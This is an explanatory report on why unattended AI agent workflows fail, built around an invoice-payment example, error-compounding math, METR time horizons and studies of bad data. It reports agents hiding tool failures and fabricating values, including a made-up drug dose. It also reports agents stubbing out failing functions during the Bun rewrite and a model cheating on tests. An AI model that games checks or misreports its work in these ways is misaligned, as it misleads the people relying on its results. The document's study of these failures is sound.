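# Why unattended AI agent workflows fail, and what people still have to check

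## What an unattended AI agent workflow is

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal. It looks something up, then uses the result to choose its next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a broader definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where an agent is any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In an unattended run, no person sees or approves anything between the instruction and the result. An unattended workflow is regular work that a company hands over to such runs. These runs can involve long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, put the figure for one 2026 model at "at least" 16 hours.

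Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic sampled, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Evidence from software may not apply to other work, because a programmer can run code to see if it works, but there is often no equally easy way to test a legal memo or a payment.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent compares each invoice with its purchase order (the record of what the company agreed to buy and at what price) and releases the payment if the two agree.

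### One run, step by step

Suppose an invoice comes in for 40 office chairs at €104.50 each, €4,180 in all. The language model can't open the purchasing database or send money. It takes in text and produces more text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. The run goes like this:

1. The harness puts together the context: a standing instruction ("pay invoices that match their purchase order"), a description of each available tool, and the text of the invoice. It sends all of this to the model.
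2. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Here it names the purchase-order lookup and gives the order number from the invoice.
3. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context: 40 chairs at €104.50.
4. The model receives the whole context again, now one step longer. The figures agree, so its next output is a call to the payment tool for €4,180.
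5. The harness passes the request to the payment system, which returns "accepted".
6. The model writes a closing message, "Invoice matched and paid". The message contains no further tool call, so the harness ends the run.

The model keeps nothing in memory between steps, so the harness has to send the growing record every time. This rereading accounts for most of the tokens (the word fragments models read and write) that agents use. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, stored text of this kind made up more than 85% of the tokens agents used, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

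The transcript is the record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The environment state is what is true in the files, databases and outside systems after the run, whatever the agent wrote. The two usually agree. But if the bank rejects the transfer an hour later because the supplier has closed that account, the transcript still ends with "paid" even though the supplier hasn't received the money.

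Researchers who test agents therefore check more than the closing message. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 test tasks. In one, the agent must set access permissions on a directory and write a file that records them. To pass, it must also carry out the prescribed configuration and validation steps. It fails if the action log shows that it opened a forbidden source of credentials, even if the final permissions are right. The same team ran five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. So it takes some work to tell whether the model caused an agent's failure.

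### The loop around the run

The six steps already form a small loop in which the model plans an action, the harness carries it out, the model judges whether the goal is met, and the cycle starts again. TechTalks' *Demystifying loop engineering* (2026) traces this design to ReAct, a 2022 method that had models alternate between reasoning and acting. It then follows the design through AutoGPT, an open-source experiment from 2023, to the "Ralph loop" of 2025, a one-line script that repeatedly restarts a coding agent on the same prompt.

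In 2026 attention moved to the outer loop, which starts the runs. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, told developers to stop prompting coding agents and instead design loops that prompt them. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described his job as writing loops. People call this loop engineering, and *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Osmani places the loop one level above the harness, where it runs on a timer, starts helper agents and finds its own next piece of work.

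In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) defines the loop specification that people are supposed to design as a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. For the invoices, the trigger could be a timer set for two every morning. The goal is that the agent has paid every new invoice or set it aside with a reason. The verification step compares payments with orders. The stopping rule ends the night's work when no invoices remain or when one has failed three times. The memory is a file of what the agent has already tried.

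Osmani's own loop is an example of how much of this work people now hand over. Every morning an automation starts an agent that reads the previous day's test failures, the open issues and the recent code changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each finding worth acting on, one helper agent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the code, and another reviews the draft against the project's written rules and existing tests. The loop then submits the fix and updates the ticket. It sends whatever it can't handle to Osmani's inbox, and the next morning's run uses the file to pick up where the last one stopped. Osmani prompts none of these steps, but warns that when the loop reports "done", that is "a claim and not a proof".

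An outer loop differs most from a person at a keyboard in the judging step. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes two features that the big platforms now build in. One reruns a prompt at fixed intervals. The other keeps the agent working until a separate small model judges that a stated condition holds. The paper notes that such judges generally see only what the agent has put into the conversation. In the chair example, the judge would see the word "accepted" but not the supplier's bank account.

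### Four degrees of supervision

How closely a person follows all this is a choice, and for the invoices it comes down to four options.

| Degree | What a person does | For 1,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Allows or blocks every tool call before it runs | 2,000 decisions, at one lookup and one payment each |
| Review of every result | Looks at each finished piece of work | 1,000 reviews |
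| Review of a sample | Looks at some finished pieces of work | For example, 50 reviews |
| None | Looks only when something comes up | A supplier phones about a missing payment |

A person takes part in the run only when each action needs approval. In the other three arrangements the run is unattended, and they differ in what happens to the result afterwards. A review after the run can come too late for payments. A reviewer who opens the file on Monday will find that the money has already been sent, unless the company holds payments until the review.

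People mix these degrees. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, describes working with five to ten agents at once, delegating a task fully when its stopping conditions and constraints are clear and reviewing the code when it needs closer attention. People also let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

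Those 40% can't be counted as unattended, because the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Many of them had apparently stopped approving the agent's actions and started watching the agent, which falls between the rows of the table.

### How much agent work runs without a person

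Nobody seems to have counted unattended runs directly. The closest thing is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic drew from customers who build their own agents on its models. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call, and 73% appeared to involve a human. Researchers checked the labels by hand and found that the "no human" labels were nearly always right, but that some calls labeled as involving a human did not. So at least 27% of the calls had no visible person behind them. That share was 33% for the most complex tasks and 13% for the simplest.

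The 27% is a share of tool calls, not of runs, so a long run with hundreds of steps counts far more than a short one. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later, and some of the calls came from tests with no real consequences. Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that releases invoice payments is therefore doing something that few agents did in early 2026.

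Ramp Economics Lab, the research arm of a company that issues corporate payment cards, concluded from spending data in November 2026 that people still direct and supervise most of what businesses spend on AI. Its economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens reasoned that autonomous agents would keep running through weekends, so a shift to autonomous work should raise the weekend share of AI use. That share fell instead. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports their finding that Sunday's share of the week's business AI tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%).

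This is decent evidence against the existence of large fleets of agents that work around the clock, but weaker evidence about unattended work in general. A loop that processes invoices on weekday mornings, because that is when they arrive, would produce the same pattern as an employee at a keyboard. Sunday's share can also fall while unattended work grows, if supervised weekday use grows faster.

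In OpenRouter's data for August 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion. These figures don't show how much work agents do unattended, because the agent total includes all tokens from agents that a person is watching. The data also cover only one platform, and most of the volume is rereading.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own coding and office agent, Codex, shows how much agent use varies. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which takes roughly three agents working day and night. One person probably couldn't follow every step of that work. But OpenAI puts no limit on its employees' use. Among business customers, about two thirds never had two agents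 working at the same time during the week studied.

Outsiders can also underestimate how much of the work people do. Meta has tested having human contractors place the phone calls that its Muse agent can't complete, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and Shivam describes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. A fair guess is that unattended work was a sizeable minority of agent activity in 2026, with a person still starting and following most of the rest. It is unclear whether that minority is growing.

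### Where an error can enter

The chair invoice can go wrong in four places.

The data may be wrong before the agent starts. For example, if a supplier has changed banks but the company's file still has the old account number, the agent can read the file correctly and still send the payment to the wrong account.

The instructions may be incomplete. Suppose the agent is told to "pay invoices that match their purchase order", and the supplier adds €85 for delivery, making the invoice €4,265 when the order was for €4,180. It's unclear whether these count as a match, and the agent may pay one such invoice and refuse the next. The instructions lack a success criterion, the stated condition under which the work counts as done and acceptable.

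The model may write €4,810 in the payment call instead of €4,180, or the harness may lose the payment system's reply, resend the request and pay twice. Both are execution errors, but a stronger model would help prevent only the swapped digits.

The check may then miss any of these errors. If it reads only the agent's closing message, it misses them all. A check that compares the amount of each payment with its invoice catches the €4,810. It misses the old bank account, because the amount is right, and the double payment, because each payment matches the invoice. A check can also block a correct payment.

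People often claim that bad data and vague success criteria cause more failures in these workflows than weak models do. If so, the hypothetical company would gain more from correcting its supplier file and defining what counts as a match than from paying for a stronger model.

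## Deciding whether a task can run without a person

Before the company hands its invoices to an agent, someone has to decide whether that is sensible. Four questions settle most of it:

1. Can someone check the result cheaply? Comparing a payment with its invoice takes seconds. Finding out whether the supplier really delivered 40 chairs takes a phone call or a walk to the warehouse.
2. Can someone undo the action? The company can delete a draft payment, but once the money has left, it has to ask the supplier to send it back.
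3. What does an error cost? Paying an €85 delivery charge that nobody agreed to costs €85. Paying into a fraudster's account costs the whole invoice.
4. How reliable is the agent on this task when it runs over and over?

The four answers depend on each other. An agent that fails a third of the time can still be useful if a quick check catches every failure and a failed attempt has no lasting effects, because the harness can try again. If nobody can check the result or undo it, the agent itself has to be reliable. Reliability is also the hardest to judge, since one good demonstration is weak evidence of how the next thousand runs will go.

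### How errors add up over a run

If a run has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing repairs an error, then the whole run succeeds with probability p^n. The chair invoice needed only two tool calls, but an agent that also checks the delivery note, the tax and the supplier's bank details might need twelve steps. At 99% per step, a twelve-step run succeeds 88.6% of the time (0.99^12), so about 114 of the 1,000 invoices go wrong. At 99.9% per step, about 12 go wrong.

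| Steps in the run | Runs that succeed at 99% per step | Runs that succeed at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88.6% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

Whether review saves money depends on how many errors there are and what each one costs. If a review costs €3 per invoice and catches every error, reviewing all 1,000 invoices costs €3,000. With 114 errors, that saves money if the average error costs more than about €26, but with 12 errors the average would have to be above €250.

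*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no errors drops to s. For a 50% chance, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

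The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the run. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a steady 99% accuracy on each turn would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

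The team then planted wrong totals in the history that the models saw. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long history but not with one full of mistakes. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely, and p^n was an overestimate.

This result held for models that answered directly. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. These tests used 2025 models on an artificial task, so the counts don't carry over to invoices. Removing old turns from the history also reduced the problem, and that finding probably does carry over, which is a reason to start every invoice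 in a fresh context.

The other assumption, that nothing repairs an error, makes p^n too pessimistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that, in transcripts of failed runs, newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat them. But an agent can only repair errors it notices. If it enters a malformed account number, the payment system returns an error and the agent can try again, but if it enters the supplier's old account number, it may get no error.

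### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it, because the steps in real work are hard to count. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve of success against human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and a stricter version uses 80%. The horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

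METR's May 2026 figure of at least 16 hours is the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a secondhand source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The uncertainty was already large for the previous Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The choice of curve also affects the estimates. In a note on its modelling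 assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This is relevant to whether a task is easy to check, because developers can train models most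 easily where software can verify the answer.

A 16-hour horizon is very little evidence about whether an agent can process the invoices unattended. Processing 1,000 invoices is one short task repeated 1,000 times, which METR wouldn't count as one long task, so the agent's failure rate on each invoice is what matters. Even an 80% success rate would mean 200 wrong invoices. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with complete instructions and a result that software can score.

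### Whether agents have a half-life

If failure followed a simple law, the company could calculate the 99% horizon from the published 50% one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes such a law. In this model, task length is the time a person would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all four-hour ones.

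Under the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore mean roughly five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Mythos Preview's reported 80% horizon is only about three hours, which suggests that even these estimates are too high when high reliability is needed.

Ord changed his mind the following February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was responding to Hamilton (2026), who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall in every model Hamilton tested, and faster still in humans. Ord accepted that agents do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than a half-life predicts. But the Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, and their estimates of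 the 99% horizon differed by a factor of twenty. Ord called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

The newest test, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), proves that steady, falling and rising failure rates within a task can all produce the same horizon curve, so these curves may not be able to show a falling failure rate at all. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time per hour on 100 easy tasks and 50% of the time per hour on 100 hard ones. In the first hour it fails on 60 of the 200 tasks, or 30%. That leaves 90 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and in the second hour it fails on 34 of those 140, or 24%. The overall rate falls because fewer of the remaining tasks are hard, even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

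Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, this comparison showed no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, it gave evidence against a steady or falling rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and longer tasks may simply be harder per minute. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

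Nobody can yet work out from a published horizon how often an agent will get a short task wrong, so the company has to measure the error rate on a large sample of its own invoices. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without an error, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it handles only 30 without an error, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

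### Success once and success every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs of a task with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that gets an invoice right 88.6% of the time then has a pass@4 of 99.98% and a pass^4 of about 62%.

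Pass^k is the measure to use for unattended work, because nobody is there to pick out the good run. Pass@k becomes relevant when an automatic check can recognize a success and the failed attempts do no damage. For example, a programmer with good tests can let an agent try four times and keep the version that passes. Pass@k doesn't suit payments, because four attempts may include one correct transfer and three wrong ones.

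Real runs don't fail independently either. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks. An analysis that Zhao cites found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

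Zhao also cites an estimate that the 50% horizon becomes about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when four runs must all succeed. If success followed a constant half-life and the runs were independent, the horizon would be four times shorter.

If the agent's failures cluster on certain kinds of invoice, such as those in a foreign currency or with partial deliveries, the company can identify those kinds through repeated test runs. It can then leave the kinds that pass every time to the agent and send the others to a person. An average success rate would not show which kinds fail.

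### What voting can repair

Repeated runs can also be combined by voting. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the agent company Lyzr split work into small actions, run each one several times on different models and take the most common answer. If each run is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, because at least three runs have to be wrong. With up to 13 runs per action, they report 3.4 errors per million actions. Confirming a rate that low by counting errors would require checking about a million actions.

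The formula holds only if the runs make different mistakes. Voting would probably fix the €4,810 that should have been €4,180, because five runs are unlikely to swap the same two digits. It wouldn't fix the supplier's old bank account, which all five runs would read from the same file. It also wouldn't settle whether an €85 delivery charge still counts as a match, because even if the runs all gave the same answer, it would be a guess.

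Voting can lower accuracy when the agent is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose the agent has to say whether an invoice matches its order, and on one type of invoice it is right only 40% of the time. A majority of five independent runs is then right about 32% of the time. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, majority voting only slightly increased the length of the runs that models could complete. The vote also has to happen before any run acts, because otherwise five runs that approve the same payment will each make it.

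### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He published an account in July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The agents took 11 days to translate the original 535,496 lines of code, which he estimated would have taken a small team a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source on what its models can do.

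Existing tests were used to check the port. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, which is neither the old program's language nor the new one's, so the same tests could run against both. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, calls this a crucial enabling factor. The agents could fail repeatedly because the tests would reveal the failures and the work was on a separate branch that no user touched.

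According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days, but none of it compiled. Most of the rest of the 11-day project went into repairs, with Sumner having the agents work through some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The tests passed on all six platforms before the 11 days ended.

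Hardly anyone approved individual steps, but Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days and fixed the process when problems appeared. Before releasing the agents on all 1,448 files, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Early on, agents working in the same copy of the code interfered with each other, so he forbade the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewing agents' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

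Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found signs of it in the copy on his computer. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the switch. That is encouraging, though users may take longer to hit mistakes that the tests don't cover.

### Phone calls for Muse

Meta's Muse agent had a seemingly much easier job, calling American businesses to book appointments, ask whether a product is in stock or get a quote. It still needed human contractors as a fallback, which Meta turned on for half of its employees. Shivam cites an internal post by a Meta vice-president, who reported that human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time in tests. The AI alone did worse, but the report doesn't give its success rate.

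A phone call has no equivalent of Bun's tests. To confirm that an appointment exists, someone has to call the business again. A failed call can also make the next one harder, because the person who answered may be less patient. One employee reported that an insurance company repeatedly hung up once it recognized an AI caller. Retrying and voting don't help in that case because every run fails for the same reason, and a stronger model helps only if the company is willing to talk to it.

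Using people as a fallback also raises privacy concerns. Meta employees worried that private details would reach the call-centre contractors, and one said the company was "one bug away" from such a leak. Meta replied that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it was using the test to build privacy protections before any public release.

Google had been in a similar position with Duplex, its own calling system. In 2019 about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. People were therefore involved in roughly 36% of calls, even though Google had limited Duplex to a few kinds of request.

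## Checking the data before the agent starts

Suppose the company has tested its agent on 300 invoices without an error and now gives it the whole month's batch. The accounting system exports the 1,000 invoices in 25 pages of 40, and one page fails to load. The agent receives 960 invoices, finds that they all match their purchase orders, pays them and reports that it matched every invoice it received. The report is true, but 40 invoices remain unpaid, and nothing in the transcript shows that they are missing.

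The 40 missing invoices show up only when someone compares the agent's 960 payments with the 1,000 invoices the company logged as they came in. Reviewing the agent's work wouldn't reveal them, because all 960 payments are correct.

Lost records, outdated data, contradictory sources and wrong units can all mislead a capable agent. So can input that is too long to read properly, or a tool that returns an error or nothing at all. In experiments on these faults, agents often carried on and delivered a normal-looking answer.

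### When a file or tool is missing

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 simple tasks, such as reading a file and answering a question about it. They sabotaged every task and counted how often the models answered as if nothing had gone wrong.

| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
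| Disabled the tools for reading files | Answers that didn't mention the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| Supplied a file without the needed information | Answers that didn't mention the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Made the file unreadable and put a similarly named decoy next to it | Answers taken from the decoy without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| Removed the download tool | Reports that didn't mention the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
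| Asked for a download that doesn't exist | Reports that didn't mention the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case the agent couldn't find the dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, so it picked a number and added a plausible explanation. When the file to download didn't exist, agents made one up in 45% of runs without any hint that they had done so. A file like that can mislead every later run that reads the same folder. GPT-5, one of the tested models, judged the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

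Guo and colleagues suggest that agents carry on because training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool failure reaches the model as a short line of text, usually without instructions on how to respond.

They also tested a third influence, the required format of the answer. Many tasks required a choice from a list or a fixed data structure. For three models that had often failed to report failures, dropping this requirement lowered the share of unreported failures from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. If the format has no option for "file missing", the agent can only fill it in by guessing. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still left 25–50% of failures unreported.

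### Why a partial result is worse than an error

Tools can also fail while reporting success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared such failures with openly reported ones. For their main analysis, they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions about fictional company records, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the right tool and made every call return something unusable.

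When the tool returned the status "error", the model always reported the failure. When the status was "ok" but the tool had blacked out the value, 45.3% of the responses were dishonest, which nearly always meant giving a value that the result didn't support. The figure was 23.3% for garbled values, 18.6% for outdated ones and 8.1% for empty results. The dishonest responses include answers that repeated the blacked-out placeholder as if it were the value. A human reader would notice this, but a payment system might accept it.

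Even a careful reader can't tell from an empty result whether nothing matched or the search failed. If the agent searches for open disputes with a supplier and gets an empty list, it will probably assume there are none and pay. Its closing message will look the same whether or not the search worked.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran the experiment closest to the lost page of invoices, reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four models 30 tasks with real files and databases, planted a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs and compared the answers with the correct ones. When a tool denied permission, the agent admitted it had failed in 78% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15%. When the tool returned only part of the data, or otherwise degraded it, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs. One agent reported "total revenue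 across all rows: 32000.00" when it had received only half the rows and the correct total was $48,750.

Sethi and colleagues found that cut-off results caused far less trouble, at 3.5%, probably because their results broke off before the requested value, so the model could tell it was missing. Missing data is harder to notice when half a table of revenues still adds up to a total, or when 960 invoices still look like a normal month.

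When tools returned partial or garbled data in Kaynar and colleagues' study, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. An instruction never to make up values lowered the share of false answers across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't lower it for partial data (38% before, 40% after). An agent that adds up an incomplete set of rows isn't making up values, so the instruction doesn't stop it.

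### Data that arrives complete but wrong

Stale data can also lead an agent to do correct work on the wrong input. Suppose the purchasing department has negotiated the price of the chairs down from €104.50 to €98, but the agent works from last week's copy of the orders. The supplier bills the old price by mistake, the invoice matches the old order, and the company overpays by €260. *SARC-DQ* (2026) calls such defects "metadata-borne" because the price looks normal and only its date, version or origin reveals the problem. *SARC-DQ* argues that a better agent is more exposed to these defects because it faithfully uses the price it receives, whereas an agent that ignores prices avoids the error by accident.

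Two sources can also disagree. The invoice may show a new bank account while the supplier file still has the old one. The payment call accepts only one account number, so the agent has to choose, and it may not mention the choice in its closing message.

Claims that a record has been checked can also affect what the agent does. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers withheld a record the agent needed, then had the requester say that the record had already been checked and was fine. That claim changed the agents' behaviour more than the missing record alone did. A fraudster can make the same kind of claim in an email that says "new account already verified".

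Converting or combining data can also introduce errors. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* that wrong times in agent software typically came from faulty date conversions. A join, which links two tables through a shared column such as the order number, can count the same money twice. If the chairs came in two deliveries, joining orders to deliveries lists the €4,180 order twice, and the sum becomes €8,360. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar mistake, where models counted people twice because a table included a total alongside the figures for men and women.

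Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested errors like these by leaving the source tables untouched and changing only what a tool returned, for example by changing a unit, using the wrong denominator or attaching a revenue figure to the wrong shop. They ran OpenAI's GPT on 118 tasks in three common agent frameworks, and its success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. In 14–26% of the runs meant to include an error, the agent never received the altered result, so the success rate in the remaining runs fell further. Each table had at most 12 rows, and rereading the source tables would usually have been enough to find the error.

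In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added flaws to tables from real datasets. They asked 53 questions, each with a clean table and up to five flawed versions of it. The flaws affected at most a tenth of the rows, and the researchers told the models in advance which kinds of flaw to look for. The table below shows how often four of the models gave exactly the right answer when they could run code.

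| Condition of the table | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.5% | 98.1% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Missing values | 20.8% | 37.7% | 73.6% | 50.9% |
| Placeholders such as 9999 | 9.4% | 41.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Implausible extremes | 8.3% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Mixed formats or units | 15.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Fields that contradict each other | 14.3% | 30.4% | 44.6% | 41.1% |

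The model and the question stayed the same within each column, so the flaws caused the drop. Models that could run code sometimes applied a standard routine, such as dropping every incomplete row, without working out what was wrong. The company could also lose invoices this way, because the routine would drop any invoice with a blank amount before the agent compared it with anything.

### More text than the agent reads

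A model can fail to use correct data if there is too much of it. When Gu and colleagues had models answer from a table without running code, accuracy fell as the table grew and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. When the models ran code, accuracy stayed roughly steady because the program went through the rows for them.

Many harnesses now save long results to a file and show the model only a pointer or a short preview. This keeps the context small, but the agent may never open the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on a chemistry simulator whose reports are up to 846,800 characters long. In one such setup, three versions of GPT-5 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs and answered from a different output file. They calculated the correct value about as often as when they received the whole report, but gave it as their answer less often.

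A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) doesn't solve this either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of reviews, although all the files would have fitted in the context window. If the company attaches a 60-page framework contract to every invoice and the price cap is on page 47, the agent may well miss it and pay above the cap. It's safer to extract the cap once, have a person confirm it and store it as a field in the purchase order.

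### Whether a better agent would notice

Stronger models notice more data problems. On clean tables, Gemma 3 27B was about 25 percentage points behind o4-mini, but on tables with implausibly extreme values it was 75 points behind. In one of Tao and Yin's frameworks, altered numbers cut GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 100% to 32%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only to 68%.

But the improvement isn't consistent. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in only 5.5% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the best result of the four models, but in 27% of the runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek overall, but gave false answers more than three times as often. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 reported every download that didn't exist, but when it couldn't open a file, it hid the failure in 62.5% of cases. The older GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5%. None of these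 four studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026 as agents, which may do better.

Kaynar and colleagues also calculated that the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in false answers, 1.6 times as much as the choice of model, which explained about 4%. This supports the claim that data matters more than the model, but only weakly, because both percentages are small. They planted a fault in every run, so the experiment can't show how often real data is bad.

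It is fair to expect a good agent to find bad data by itself, as an experienced bookkeeper would, when it has access to the correct information. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid facts that determined whether an action was allowed. Giving the agents a separate tool for looking up those facts reduced unsafe actions in all ten models, although the models differed in whether they looked them up. Tao and Yin found that retrying helped when the second attempt could reach correct data, but when Tao and Yin kept altering the results, agents continued to adopt wrong answers even after checking.

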